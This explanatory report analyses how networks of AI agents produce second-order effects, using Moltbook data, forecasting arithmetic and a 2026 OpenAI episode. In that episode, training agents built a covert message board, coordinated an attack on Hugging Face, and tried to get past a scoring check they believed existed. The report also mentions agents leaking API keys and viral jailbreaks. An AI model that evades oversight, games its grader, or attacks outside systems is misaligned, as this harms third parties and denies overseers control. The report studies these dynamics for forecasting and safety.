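# Forecasting the second-order effects of networks of AI agents

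## What agent networks are and what has to be forecast

A language model is a system that has learnt from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps rather than only answer a question. Many agents form an agent network when they can read or change something they share, such as a forum or a file. A network is harder to predict than a single agent because each agent's actions depend partly on what the others have left behind, and because people and institutions respond to the results. Agents are also becoming more capable and more numerous, so a forecaster has to decide which of today's conditions will still hold when the effects arrive.

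### How agents come to affect each other

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes two steps that an agent's program repeats. First, it sends the language model a prompt containing the task and an account of what has happened so far, and asks for the next action. Then it carries out that action, such as opening a web page or running code, and adds the result to the account. Because the results pile up, the program stores them outside the model and tries to include a usable summary in each new prompt.

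An agent's memory is therefore mostly ordinary text in a file somewhere, so if two agents have access to the same file, either can read what the other wrote. Shared memory is any store that several agents write to and read from, such as a forum, a wiki or a folder of notes, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. Shared tools connect agents too. Two agents that use the same booking system affect each other even if neither reads what the other writes.

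In *AI: the swarm is here*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli discusses a message board that a group of OpenAI's agents used in 2026. He writes that no agent needed to know everything, because the board allowed useful information to persist and travel. Persistence matters as much as travel here, because the agent that reads a note may start running a week after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

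News reports often use the word "swarm", which CBS News defines as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal (*What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*). Agent networks are a broader class, in which agents may serve different owners and pursue unrelated goals. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects interactions between the agents of different people and firms to become routine. These agents would negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which job applications reach a shortlist, mostly without a person looking at the exchange.

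An invented example shows how one agent's tip can have wide effects. A museum puts about 40 cancelled tickets back on its website at seven each morning. An agent searching for a ticket for its owner discovers this after several failed attempts, buys one, and posts the tip on a forum that other agents read. Those agents store the tip and go to the site at seven when their owners next ask for a ticket. Most succeed, and some post that it worked. After some weeks the tickets sell out within a second, and visitors who used to buy one over breakfast find none left. The museum's staff see the traffic, start releasing tickets at random times, and delete the page that explained the old system. A rival attraction instead starts publishing pages that it hopes agents will find and repeat. The old tip stays in thousands of agents' memories, and they keep checking the museum's site at seven for tickets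 that no longer appear then.

No agent in this chain malfunctioned or broke a rule. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) conclude that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough, because the safety of collaborating agents depends on the world they share.

### First-order and second-order effects

The first-order effect of the museum tip is that some owners get tickets. A second-order effect is a consequence of how agents, people and institutions respond to the direct effects of the agents' work. Two examples are the staff's decision to release tickets at random and the rival's pages written for machines.

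In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton published the classic statement of the underlying problem, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He asked why people who act with a clear purpose so often cause things they did not foresee. Sometimes they lack knowledge. Sometimes they make an error, commonly by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may also fail to consider further consequences because they urgently want the immediate result or are committed to some basic value. Finally, a public prediction can prevent its own fulfilment by changing the situation it describes. The museum tip is a small prediction of this kind ("there will be tickets at seven"), and it holds only until enough agents act on it.

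Merton also distinguished formally organised action, where someone has usually stated a purpose, from the separate acts of many individuals. Agent networks come in both forms. A company that starts a thousand agents on one task can compare the outcome with its plan. When agents belonging to thousands of owners meet on a forum, no one has a plan for the whole or is responsible for foreseeing the combined effects of their separate tasks.

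His word was "unanticipated", but he and many later writers came to use "unintended" as a synonym. The difference matters to a forecaster because an effect can be unintended but anticipated. The museum's staff, for example, may foresee that random release times will annoy regular visitors, and accept this. The term "second-order" is also ambiguous. Sadeh, writing on the Apollo programme, equates first-order impacts with intended ones and second-order impacts with unintended ones, and finds that Apollo's effects on society were mostly second-order. That usage and the definition above usually pick out the same events, but not always. Someone might post a false tip to make other people's agents flood a competitor's website. The flood is intended, but it is still a second-order effect because it happens only through the agents' response to the post.

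Raymond Bauer, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, took up the technological side of the question in *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), written with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp. The book came out of a project that NASA, the American space agency, began funding in 1962. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran the project, and in *Space Exploration and Society* it describes the task as examining the means of anticipating, detecting and measuring the secondary effects of space exploration on American life. The researchers had trouble well before they got to prediction. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators*, they lacked the data to detect such effects and a systematic framework for analysing them, so some of them began designing the missing statistics. Similarly, nobody can say how much the agents changed at the museum unless someone recorded how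 quickly tickets sold before they arrived.

### The current point and the current slope

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the terms "current point" and "current slope" in January 2026 to explain why people disagreed so sharply about Moltbook, a web forum for AI agents. The current point is what a system does today, and the current slope is how fast it is changing. A forecast from the current point assumes that the system will keep doing what it does now, while a forecast from the current slope assumes that it will keep changing at the same rate.

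Suppose that 5 agents come to the museum's site at seven in the first week after the tip, 10 in the second and 20 in the third, each buying one ticket a day. One observer sees no problem, because agents take 20 of the 40 tickets and half remain for everyone else. Another notes that the number of agents has doubled twice and expects 40 next week, which would leave none for anyone else. They agree on the figures but disagree about whether the number of agents or its growth rate will stay the same, and a more careful count of this week's visitors can't settle that. Sometimes their views are compatible, since the first may be thinking of tomorrow and the second of next month.

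The second observer has the better forecast for week four. But the same doubling gives 2,560 agents in week ten and more than 2.6 million in week twenty, which is absurd for one museum. A trend is a reliable guide only while the conditions that sustain it last. Forecasters must also choose whether a constant rate means adding a fixed amount or multiplying by a fixed factor, which matters a great deal for measurements of the length of task that AI agents can complete. Neither observer has said anything about what the museum's staff will do.

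Railways show how badly both kinds of forecast can go wrong. *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), an earlier volume from the NASA project, compared the two technologies, and NASA's chief historian Steven Dick (2008) summarises its findings in *The Societal Impact of Space Flight*. Twenty years after railways began in America, more miles of canal than of railway were being built, and it was not clear that railways could make a profit. Railways had their greatest impact fifty years after they began, and their secondary consequences often mattered more than the purposes for which people had built them. The comparison with canals is of construction rates, so even an observer who looked only at how fast each system was growing would have favoured canals.

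Sometimes forecasters have hardly any trend to extrapolate. In June 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because they worked in isolation. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, published by Understanding AI, recounts that researchers had tried to make agents cooperate and nothing had worked very well. Thirteen months after Brown's comparison, hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided up the work of a cyberattack among themselves. In the meantime, OpenAI had begun to train some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. A forecaster who knew about this change in training had at least a reason to expect better cooperation, even though the earlier failures offered no trend to extend.

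### Why effects need not grow in proportion

Forecasting takes more than counting agents, because doubling the number of agents doesn't always double the effect. Several things cause this, and the museum has all of them.

A threshold is the point at which a small further change in some quantity alters the kind of outcome, not only its size. As long as no more than 40 agents follow the tip, they all get tickets. Once there are more than 40, some agents fail to get tickets and other visitors get none, even though the forty-first agent behaves exactly like the fortieth.

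Feedback is an effect that strengthens or weakens its own cause. Each post that says the tip worked brings more agents to the site, which strengthens the effect. Once the tickets run out, reports of failure should weaken it.

Delay is the time between a cause and the moment when anyone can see or correct its effect. If the museum's staff review the traffic once a month, the number of agents can double four times between reviews. Public authorities are often slower still. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that policy often requires evidence of harm before legislators or administrators will act.

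Agents' behaviour is correlated when they act alike because they share a model, a data source or a rule, rather than because they agreed to. A thousand agents that run on the same model and have stored the same sentence may all request the tickets in the same second, whereas a thousand people who heard about them would turn up at scattered times, and some would forget.

The museum's staff changed the release times, which is an example of adaptation by those affected. Forecasts can also cause such adaptation. The encyclopedia entry *Social Forecasting* gives Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because a prediction of its failure leads depositors to withdraw their money, and adds that such "self-altering" predictions can also defeat themselves. If someone publishes a warning about an agent network, its operators may change how they run it, and the warning will then look mistaken even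 if it was sound when written.

### How many pairs there are, and how few of them interact

The number of agents matters in a further way, which a short calculation brings out. In a group of *n* agents, each can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of distinct pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Doubling the number of agents in a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Karpathy put the number of agents on Moltbook at 150,000, which gives about 11.2 billion pairs.

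Most of these pairs never interact, so the count is only an upper limit on how many will. Suppose that each of 150,000 agents reads twenty posts a day, each by a different agent. Those 3 million readings can connect at most 3 million pairs, or less than 0.03% of the total. If the group doubles and each agent still reads twenty posts a day, the number of readings also doubles, while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. Actual contact therefore depends on the agents' reading habits and the forum's ranking rules, which the formula doesn't include.

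The bound still matters because any of the 11.2 billion pairs can become active when one agent reads what another wrote. With a common store, this requires only one connection per agent. Without one, linking every agent to every other would take billions of separate connections. Agents also tend to read the same posts. If the forum's front page shows everyone the same post, one agent reaches 149,999 others in a day, even if the average number of contacts is low. A forecaster therefore learns more from who reads what, and from how evenly the reading is spread, than from the number of members.

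### The seven cases

Four of the cases below directly concern AI agents or language models: Moltbook in early 2026; the message board that OpenAI's agents shared between May and July of that year; the growth from 2019 to 2026 in the length of task that AI systems can complete; and experiments in which groups of language models settle on shared conventions. Three begin with a topic outside AI and move to a related one within it. The case on epidemics leads to text that spreads itself from agent to agent, the one on petrol prices to algorithms that set prices in competition with each other, and the one on the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" to AI investors that react to the same signal. Each case covers what an observer could have known early on, what they would have forecast from the current point and from the current slope, and what happened.

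This report draws on outside cases, such as epidemics and markets, because agent networks are so young. Most have existed for months, and a forecast about one of them often has no outcome yet to compare it with. Epidemics and markets have long records, and researchers have worked out in some detail how a small change in them becomes a large one. The risk is that readers will mistake a general resemblance for evidence. Dick reports that the contributors to the railway volume treated historical analogy as suggestive, not predictive, and advised using as much empirical detail as possible and avoiding analogies drawn from vague generalities. Epidemics and markets also differ from agent networks, since a virus can't read a warning about itself and no developer can replace every trader in a market overnight with a newer version. An outside case should therefore inform a forecast about agents only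 through a specific mechanism that both share, such as spread that depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces.

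## Moltbook: the early evidence on a network of agents

Moltbook is a web forum where AI agents write the posts and people, at least officially, can only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called "submolts", reply to each other in threads, and vote posts up or down. The votes an agent receives add up to a public score called karma. Almost everything on the site was public, so several research groups copied its contents within days or weeks of the launch, and one group has followed it for eight months.

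### How agents joined and what they shared

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer, connects to messaging apps and carries out tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how such an agent got to Moltbook. OpenClaw reads "skills", text files that each explain how to do something. Its scheduler, the "heartbeat", wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. An owner installed Moltbook's skill, which contained an instruction for the agent to add an item to its checklist. If 30 minutes had passed since its last visit, the agent was to download a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow it. From then on the agent came back without prompting, looked at the feed, perhaps commented or posted, and stopped until the next heartbeat. Registration took a single request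 to the server, after which a person confirmed the account by email and with a post on X.

The agents therefore shared a memory, which was the forum itself, and an instruction file, which they all fetched from the same server. Whoever edited that file could change what tens of thousands of agents did on their next visit, a kind of control that human forums don't have. Moltbook's files also contained suggested topics, such as life as an agent and something the agent had helped "your human" with that day (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*).

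It is less clear what the agents themselves remembered. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents kept no memory between sessions, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes them as drawing on context from earlier interactions. Owners configure their agents differently, so each description may be true of some agents.

### What Karpathy and Clark expected

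Karpathy first called Moltbook "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", where "takeoff" means a period in which AI progress accelerates out of human control. When critics accused him of overhyping the site, he agreed that much of the activity was spam, scams and low-quality text, that people had explicitly prompted or faked many posts to turn attention into advertising income, and that language models had talked to each other in loops before. He called the site a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their computers, adding that he had been scared even when running his own in an isolated environment.

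His argument rested on the network's size and the trend. Nobody had previously connected so many agents, 150,000 by his count, through one lasting shared memory. Each was fairly capable and had its own data, tools and instructions. Capability and numbers were both rising, and he thought such networks might reach millions of agents. He compared Moltbook to a toddler version of the early stages of an AI takeover in science fiction. He was not sure that a coordinated takeover would follow, but he was certain of a large-scale computer security mess.

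He then listed other possible consequences. Texts might spread from agent to agent like viruses. Jailbreaks, texts that get a model to break its own rules, might become more potent as they circulated, which Karpathy called "gain of function", a term from experiments that make pathogens more capable. Networks might settle into odd attractor states, patterns that a system keeps falling back into from many starting points. Many agents might act in unison like a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one controller. Both agents and people might develop delusions. He accepted that he might be overhyping what people could see that day, but said he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle.

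Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a similar view on 1 February. In *Into the mist*, he compared Moltbook to a demonstration by the Wright brothers, because earlier experiments had mostly involved tens or hundreds of agents and this one had tens of thousands in messy real-world conditions. He put his expectations as questions. What happens when agents have a cryptocurrency to trade with each other, or when people and agents can post paid tasks for each other? What if someone trains new models on the posts that led to rich discussion or solved real problems, and those models then join the site? How might agents use the shared store to influence newcomers that arrive with no history, or to coordinate on a large scale? What happens when freely downloadable models are good enough to run such agents, so that no company can switch them off?

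Neither Karpathy nor Clark gave dates or probabilities, so their statements are hard to score, but they are still useful for forecasting. Karpathy named effects that researchers can look for. Most of Clark's questions are about changes in conditions, such as payment or training on the forum's own posts, that would make today's behaviour a poor guide to future behaviour.

### The sceptics' case and Alexander's test

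A careful sceptic could accept that the posts existed and still deny that interaction between agents had produced anything. Evidence supported each of three other explanations.

Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) note in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype* that an agent is on Moltbook only because a person gave it access. That person can also tell it what to write. The owner of a bot behind one highly upvoted post said in a comment on Import AI, Clark's newsletter, that the bot had no general abilities as an agent and very little understanding of the site. A simple script made it post and comment periodically.

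Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts on X about the site were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. Several posts about agents wanting to talk in private appear to have been advertisements. Li adds that the news site 404 Media found a vulnerability in Moltbook's database that let people post as any agent.

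That leaves imitation. Language models have learnt from enormous amounts of human discussion, so a model placed in a copy of Reddit will write like a Reddit user, and a reader who hopes or fears to see a society of machines will find one. The technologist Perry Metzger compared the site to a Rorschach test, according to Futurism. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander described asking his own copy of the model Claude to take part. Its comments were much like all the others, which he took as a sign that the site was not trivially made up. The result also supports the sceptics, because if time on the forum had changed the other agents, a newcomer should not sound like them.

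In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander then proposed settling the matter by asking whether a post has real causes and real effects, which doesn't require deciding whether agents mean what they write. By this standard, someone playing a barbarian warlord becomes one for all practical purposes if he robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. An agent might complain that its owner makes it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site. The post has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site and is more likely to complain when the code is full of bugs. It has a real effect if the agent later avoids similar projects when it has a choice. If agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the religion has a real effect if their owners' work stops one day a week.

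After Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander had found little that passed the test. A prominent agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messages between agents, but its user had created the app it recommended. The same agent had adopted *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity, from an agent whose owner relied on that agent for reminders of prayer times. This looks like a real effect of one agent on another, but Alexander suspected that the idea had spread through the separate app rather than on Moltbook, and he knew of no other case like it. Agents noticed the spammers among them but did almost nothing about them.

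The test gives its clearest positive result on security. Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents posting API keys, the codes that give a program access to an account. Such a key works even if the agent that posted it was role-playing.

### How much the agents replied to each other

Nearly all the researchers who counted replies found very few. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the platform's first three and a half days. In that time, 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, typically within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. No thread went more than five levels deep. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates made up 16.1% of messages. In 40 days of data, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads.

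The studies differ much more on reciprocity, the share of contacts that go both ways. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets covering the first month and found reciprocity at one-seventh of Holtz's figure.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Li | 27 January–10 February | 55,932 | 447,043 | 1.1% |
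| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,811 (post authors) | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies measure two-way contact. Holtz counts links in each direction separately and reports the share that are returned. His network has 70,145 such links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had contact both ways. Those pairs account for 19.7% of the links but only 10.9% of all pairs, and Feng and colleagues describe their measure in terms of pairs.

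Li's figure of 1.1% is probably also too low because the data are incomplete. Li had complete comment threads for only 11.6% of the comments on the site, and missing links lower measured reciprocity. If a researcher records one link in three, both links in a mutual pair appear only one time in nine, and measured reciprocity falls to a third of its true value. Li's network for two weeks has slightly fewer links than Holtz's for three and a half days, so it almost certainly misses many. Some of the decline since the first days may still be real. Accounts that commented on thousands of posts arrived in early February, and each of their comments added a contact that nobody returned. All four figures are below the range of roughly 20% to 70% that these papers cite for human networks, though Holtz's is only just below it.

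Two other disagreements have simpler explanations. Feng and colleagues report that 65.6% of posts received no comment, compared with 5.4% in Holtz's data. But 57.2% of the posts in Feng's dataset are machine-readable messages for creating a digital token, which give readers little to answer. Almost all of them were posted after Holtz stopped collecting data. Zerhoudi and colleagues call 85.6% of conversations flat, meaning that no reply ever received a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues put the figure at 13.2%. De Marzo's figure covers only discussions with at least 25 comments, where at least one nested reply is much more likely.

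De Marzo and colleagues have by far the largest dataset, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents up to 6 October 2026. They found several patterns that also hold on human sites. A few posts attract most of the comments. A ten-hour-old post receives new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Bigger discussions branch more widely, but their chains of replies are hardly any longer. Upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments on Reddit, but more slowly on Moltbook. There they rise with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with twice as many comments has about 1.7 times as many upvotes.

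These regularities are weak evidence of social life among agents. Holtz points out that heavy concentration and short paths between members also appear in many networks that are not social. The human-like patterns also describe only the data left after De Marzo and colleagues removed 33,578 posts that bots had flooded. Those posts were only 0.8% of the total but carried about half of all the stored comments.

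More importantly, these studies measured replies rather than reading, because reading leaves no public trace. In the museum example from the previous section, the tip spread to agents that read it and never replied. Shallow threads therefore show that the agents barely conversed, but not how much they learned from each other.

### Telling human from autonomous posting

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those with a person behind them, using only the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in should make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap, which is 0 when the gaps are all equal. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with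 at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li also looked for the first appearance on Moltbook of six phenomena that had made headlines, and traced none of them to a clearly regular poster. Talk of consciousness, the joke religion "Crustafarianism" and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with irregular posters. Manifestos against humanity began with an agent in the middle range of regularity. The phrase "my human" appeared in Moltbook's own instruction file, and the origin of claims about a secret language was unclear.

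The method has a serious weakness, because a fully autonomous agent can easily post at irregular intervals. Suppose an agent wakes exactly on schedule and each time decides, with probability *p*, to post something. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

√(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts on one visit in ten scores 0.95, close to the human-influenced group, even though no person is involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. Its posting is even more irregular if it runs on a laptop that its owner closes at night. The opposite error is also possible. The simple script behind the bot in the Import AI comment posted periodically, so it might well have counted as autonomous. The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents acted on their own, and the 54.8% probably includes many that did.

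Li validates the method mainly with a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February. A person then had to log every agent in again. Li reports that irregular posters returned first and made up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours. Elsewhere, Li reports a high share of regular posters between 3 and 6 February, and explains it by saying that they needed no reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. Both figures can be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other.

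Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards, which Li reads as a sign that people had been keeping them going. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's file, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, so a drop after the outage can't by itself show that people wrote the posts. The tracing of the six phenomena is stronger evidence, and gives good reason to doubt that the famous posts arose spontaneously.

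*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that the site has no human users in the interaction loop, which is hard to defend given what 404 Media found. De Marzo and colleagues argue more cautiously that the volume of activity makes sustained human control of individual exchanges implausible. This is a persuasive argument against the idea that people type the posts themselves, but an owner can still shape thousands of posts with one standing instruction.

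### Rewards, norms and the instruction file

Feng and colleagues concluded that the agents responded to approval and enforced rules on each other. Their evidence that agents responded to approval is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They took each agent's most upvoted post and measured how much of the agent's output came afterwards. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those with little, so many agents posted less after their greatest success than before it. Agents that stay active longer also have more time to collect karma, which alone could produce the pattern.

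They also found that 71% of the agents they could test moved away from their self-descriptions after their most popular post. But the self-descriptions were weak predictors of what agents posted to begin with. Only 5.83% of posts matched their author's description closely enough to pass a threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and descriptions pass. Similarity also declined in general over an agent's first week, so time may explain some of the apparent effect of reward.

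Feng and colleagues draw their evidence on norms from a flood of token messages. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. The researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of these complained. Some came from communities the flood had not reached. They call this norm enforcement. Zerhoudi and colleagues judged the site's system for filtering out bad content to be broken, and found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had a downvote. The two findings are compatible because agents objected in words but rarely used downvotes, the one tool that could have pushed the messages down the page.

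The instruction file did change agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the platform's files to identify six changes within 40 days, then compared activity before and after. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, took effect at once. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved the number of posts per day.

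Before-and-after comparisons can mistake a coincidence for a cause, and much else was happening on the site in those weeks. But the mechanism is clear, since agents fetched the file and followed its steps. This is a strong form of correlated behaviour. An observer could have predicted much of the next day's activity by reading the file, but would have missed the correlation by reading only the posts.

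### Why the first weeks misled in both directions

Moltbook's number of accounts impressed people most. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and the homepage later displayed over 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But the security firm Wiz, as cited by De Marzo and colleagues, found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped a person from registering accounts in a loop. At about the time Karpathy wrote of 150,000 agents, Holtz found only 6,159 that had ever posted or commented. Karpathy's figure implies 11.2 billion possible pairs of agents. Holtz's reply network had about 18 million possible pairs, of which 63,246 had been in contact.

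Most people saw an unrepresentative selection of Moltbook posts. Readers outside the site saw screenshots that others had chosen because they were alarming or funny, and some of these were forged. The site's own rankings were no more reliable. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, but votes were easy to fake. Alexander noticed a post with 316,416 upvotes when the site had fewer agents than that.

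The site also changed so fast that a correct description went out of date within days. Holtz's sample ends on 31 January, when nearly every post drew a comment. On 5 February, four accounts left about 118,000 comments, sometimes within seconds of each other. Li attributes 32% of all comments to these accounts, but that is a share of the comments collected up to then. Their known output is about 3.4% of the 3.86 million comments on the site by 10 February. By 9 February, almost everything posted was token messages. Studies also disagree about which day was busiest. Zerhoudi and colleagues place the surge in posting on 11 and 12 February, at 148,897 posts a day, well below the count by Feng and colleagues for 9 February. Their crawlers evidently collected different parts of the surge.

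Enthusiasts were therefore wrong about the number of agents and the origin of the famous posts. Sceptics had good grounds for dismissing the posts, but some judged the whole network by them. The network's security failures and common source of instructions were real regardless of whether the agents said anything interesting.

### What became of the site and of the forecasts

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 (Reuters, 10 March, cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues), after the initial surge in activity had ended. De Marzo and colleagues count nearly 124,000 active agents in the busiest week of the launch, and they find that the number has since fallen more than tenfold. In early October, the site still received each day roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments, but only a few tens of new active agents. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler has missed about 15% of new posts since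 June, far too few to explain the decline.

Anyone who assumed on 31 January that Moltbook would stay shallow and full of spam would have been broadly right eight months later. Extrapolating its growth would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Holtz counts 1 post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th. The slowest daily growth in that period was ninefold. If even that rate had continued, the site would have had more than 5 million posts on 2 February, but it was offline that day.

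That failure doesn't refute Karpathy, because his slope described the capability and number of agents in general, not the popularity of one website. His individual predictions had mixed results on Moltbook. The security mess was already under way when he wrote, and correlated activity appeared within two weeks, through the token flood and the instruction file. The evidence for text that spreads by itself is only suggestive. A third of early messages were copies, but a spammer who posts the same line two thousand times also produces copies, and nobody showed that agents passed a text on because they had read it.

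The evidence for attractor states is equally uncertain. Holtz found identity-related words in 68.1% of distinct messages, but his list includes common words such as "think" and "feel", and the platform had suggested the topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues document agents discussing attack methods, with no sign that jailbreaks became more effective as they spread. The clearest cases of delusion were people who mistook staged posts for a machine mind awakening, and Li reports that a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%.

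Moltbook provided no evidence of the large-scale coordination through a shared store that Clark had asked about. That evidence came within months from a much smaller network, the message board that OpenAI's agents shared from May to July.

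## OpenAI's agents and their shared message board, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Two METR staff and a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. Unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, these investigators had the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

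### How the board grew

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note asking for the file in a place where other agents might find it. According to OpenAI, other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes gradually turned into a message board. By 4 July the agents were so active that they brought down the internal system they were using. OpenAI replaced the system, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

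OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once on one of these tests, a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on its task started a new board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. METR found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

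After six hours, the board had 76 agents. A forecast that the number would stay at 76 through 13 July would have been too low by a factor of 16. Forecasts based on recent growth would have varied widely depending on the method. The board had gained 23 agents in the previous three hours, an increase of 43%. Adding 23 agents every three hours gives about 960 by the end of 13 July, while growth of 43% every three hours gives tens of millions, far more than OpenAI was running.

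The forecast of 960 comes close partly by luck. The number of agents on the board depended on how many OpenAI had started, so a forecaster would have needed OpenAI's launch schedule as much as the growth curve. Many agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why.

None of these calculations would have identified Hugging Face as a target. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in activity against the company. One agent found a weakness in the company's systems, another confirmed it, and by the afternoon over 90% had joined. They had all received the same news, and the number of agents had not crossed any obvious threshold.

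Few of the agents seem to have been following orders. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in learning about the program that would score their tasks, and 25 as acting on an assignment or an agreed division of labour. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, but the gap is large. Most of the agents apparently acted alike because they had the same aim and had read the same posts, which makes this a case of correlated behaviour.

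### What OpenAI could have known

People inside OpenAI had better evidence than a count of agents. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents using the first board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. After the breakdown on 4 July, OpenAI repaired technical weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been communicating on this scale.

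Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

By early July, someone who knew about the first board had good reason to expect another if similar agents ran under similar conditions. Agents started at least two on 8 July, and the less popular one was about five hours older. Predicting that some board would attract the agents would have been much easier than predicting which one.

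The new board went from its first message to a mass attack in less than three days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack escalated, and the delay made the problem worse. Even a weekly review of the agents' activity might not have caught the episode until it was over.

### What shared memory added

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the program would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but most of the later work on the board, including the attack on Hugging Face, grew out of attempts to get past one. Shared memory spread this mistake along with the correct findings, because agents included it in their notes to newcomers.

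The board also let agents pool observations that meant little on their own. Some agents' working environments crashed and restarted without warning, and one agent asked whether others had seen this. An early theory was that environments restarted when they ran out of memory, but agents dropped it after others reported restarts without heavy memory use. One agent later set up automatic logs to distinguish between the remaining explanations. After two large waves of restarts, an agent predicted that the next would follow after a similar interval and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time.

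Agents divided up the work by claiming parts of a problem, taking charge of shared files and asking others to wait or object. These conventions often worked, but not always. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances of passing their own task. An agent working alone can't learn from an experiment that ends its run, but other agents in a network can if the result reaches the board. METR therefore concluded that some of the experiments would have been impossible for a single agent, however long it ran.

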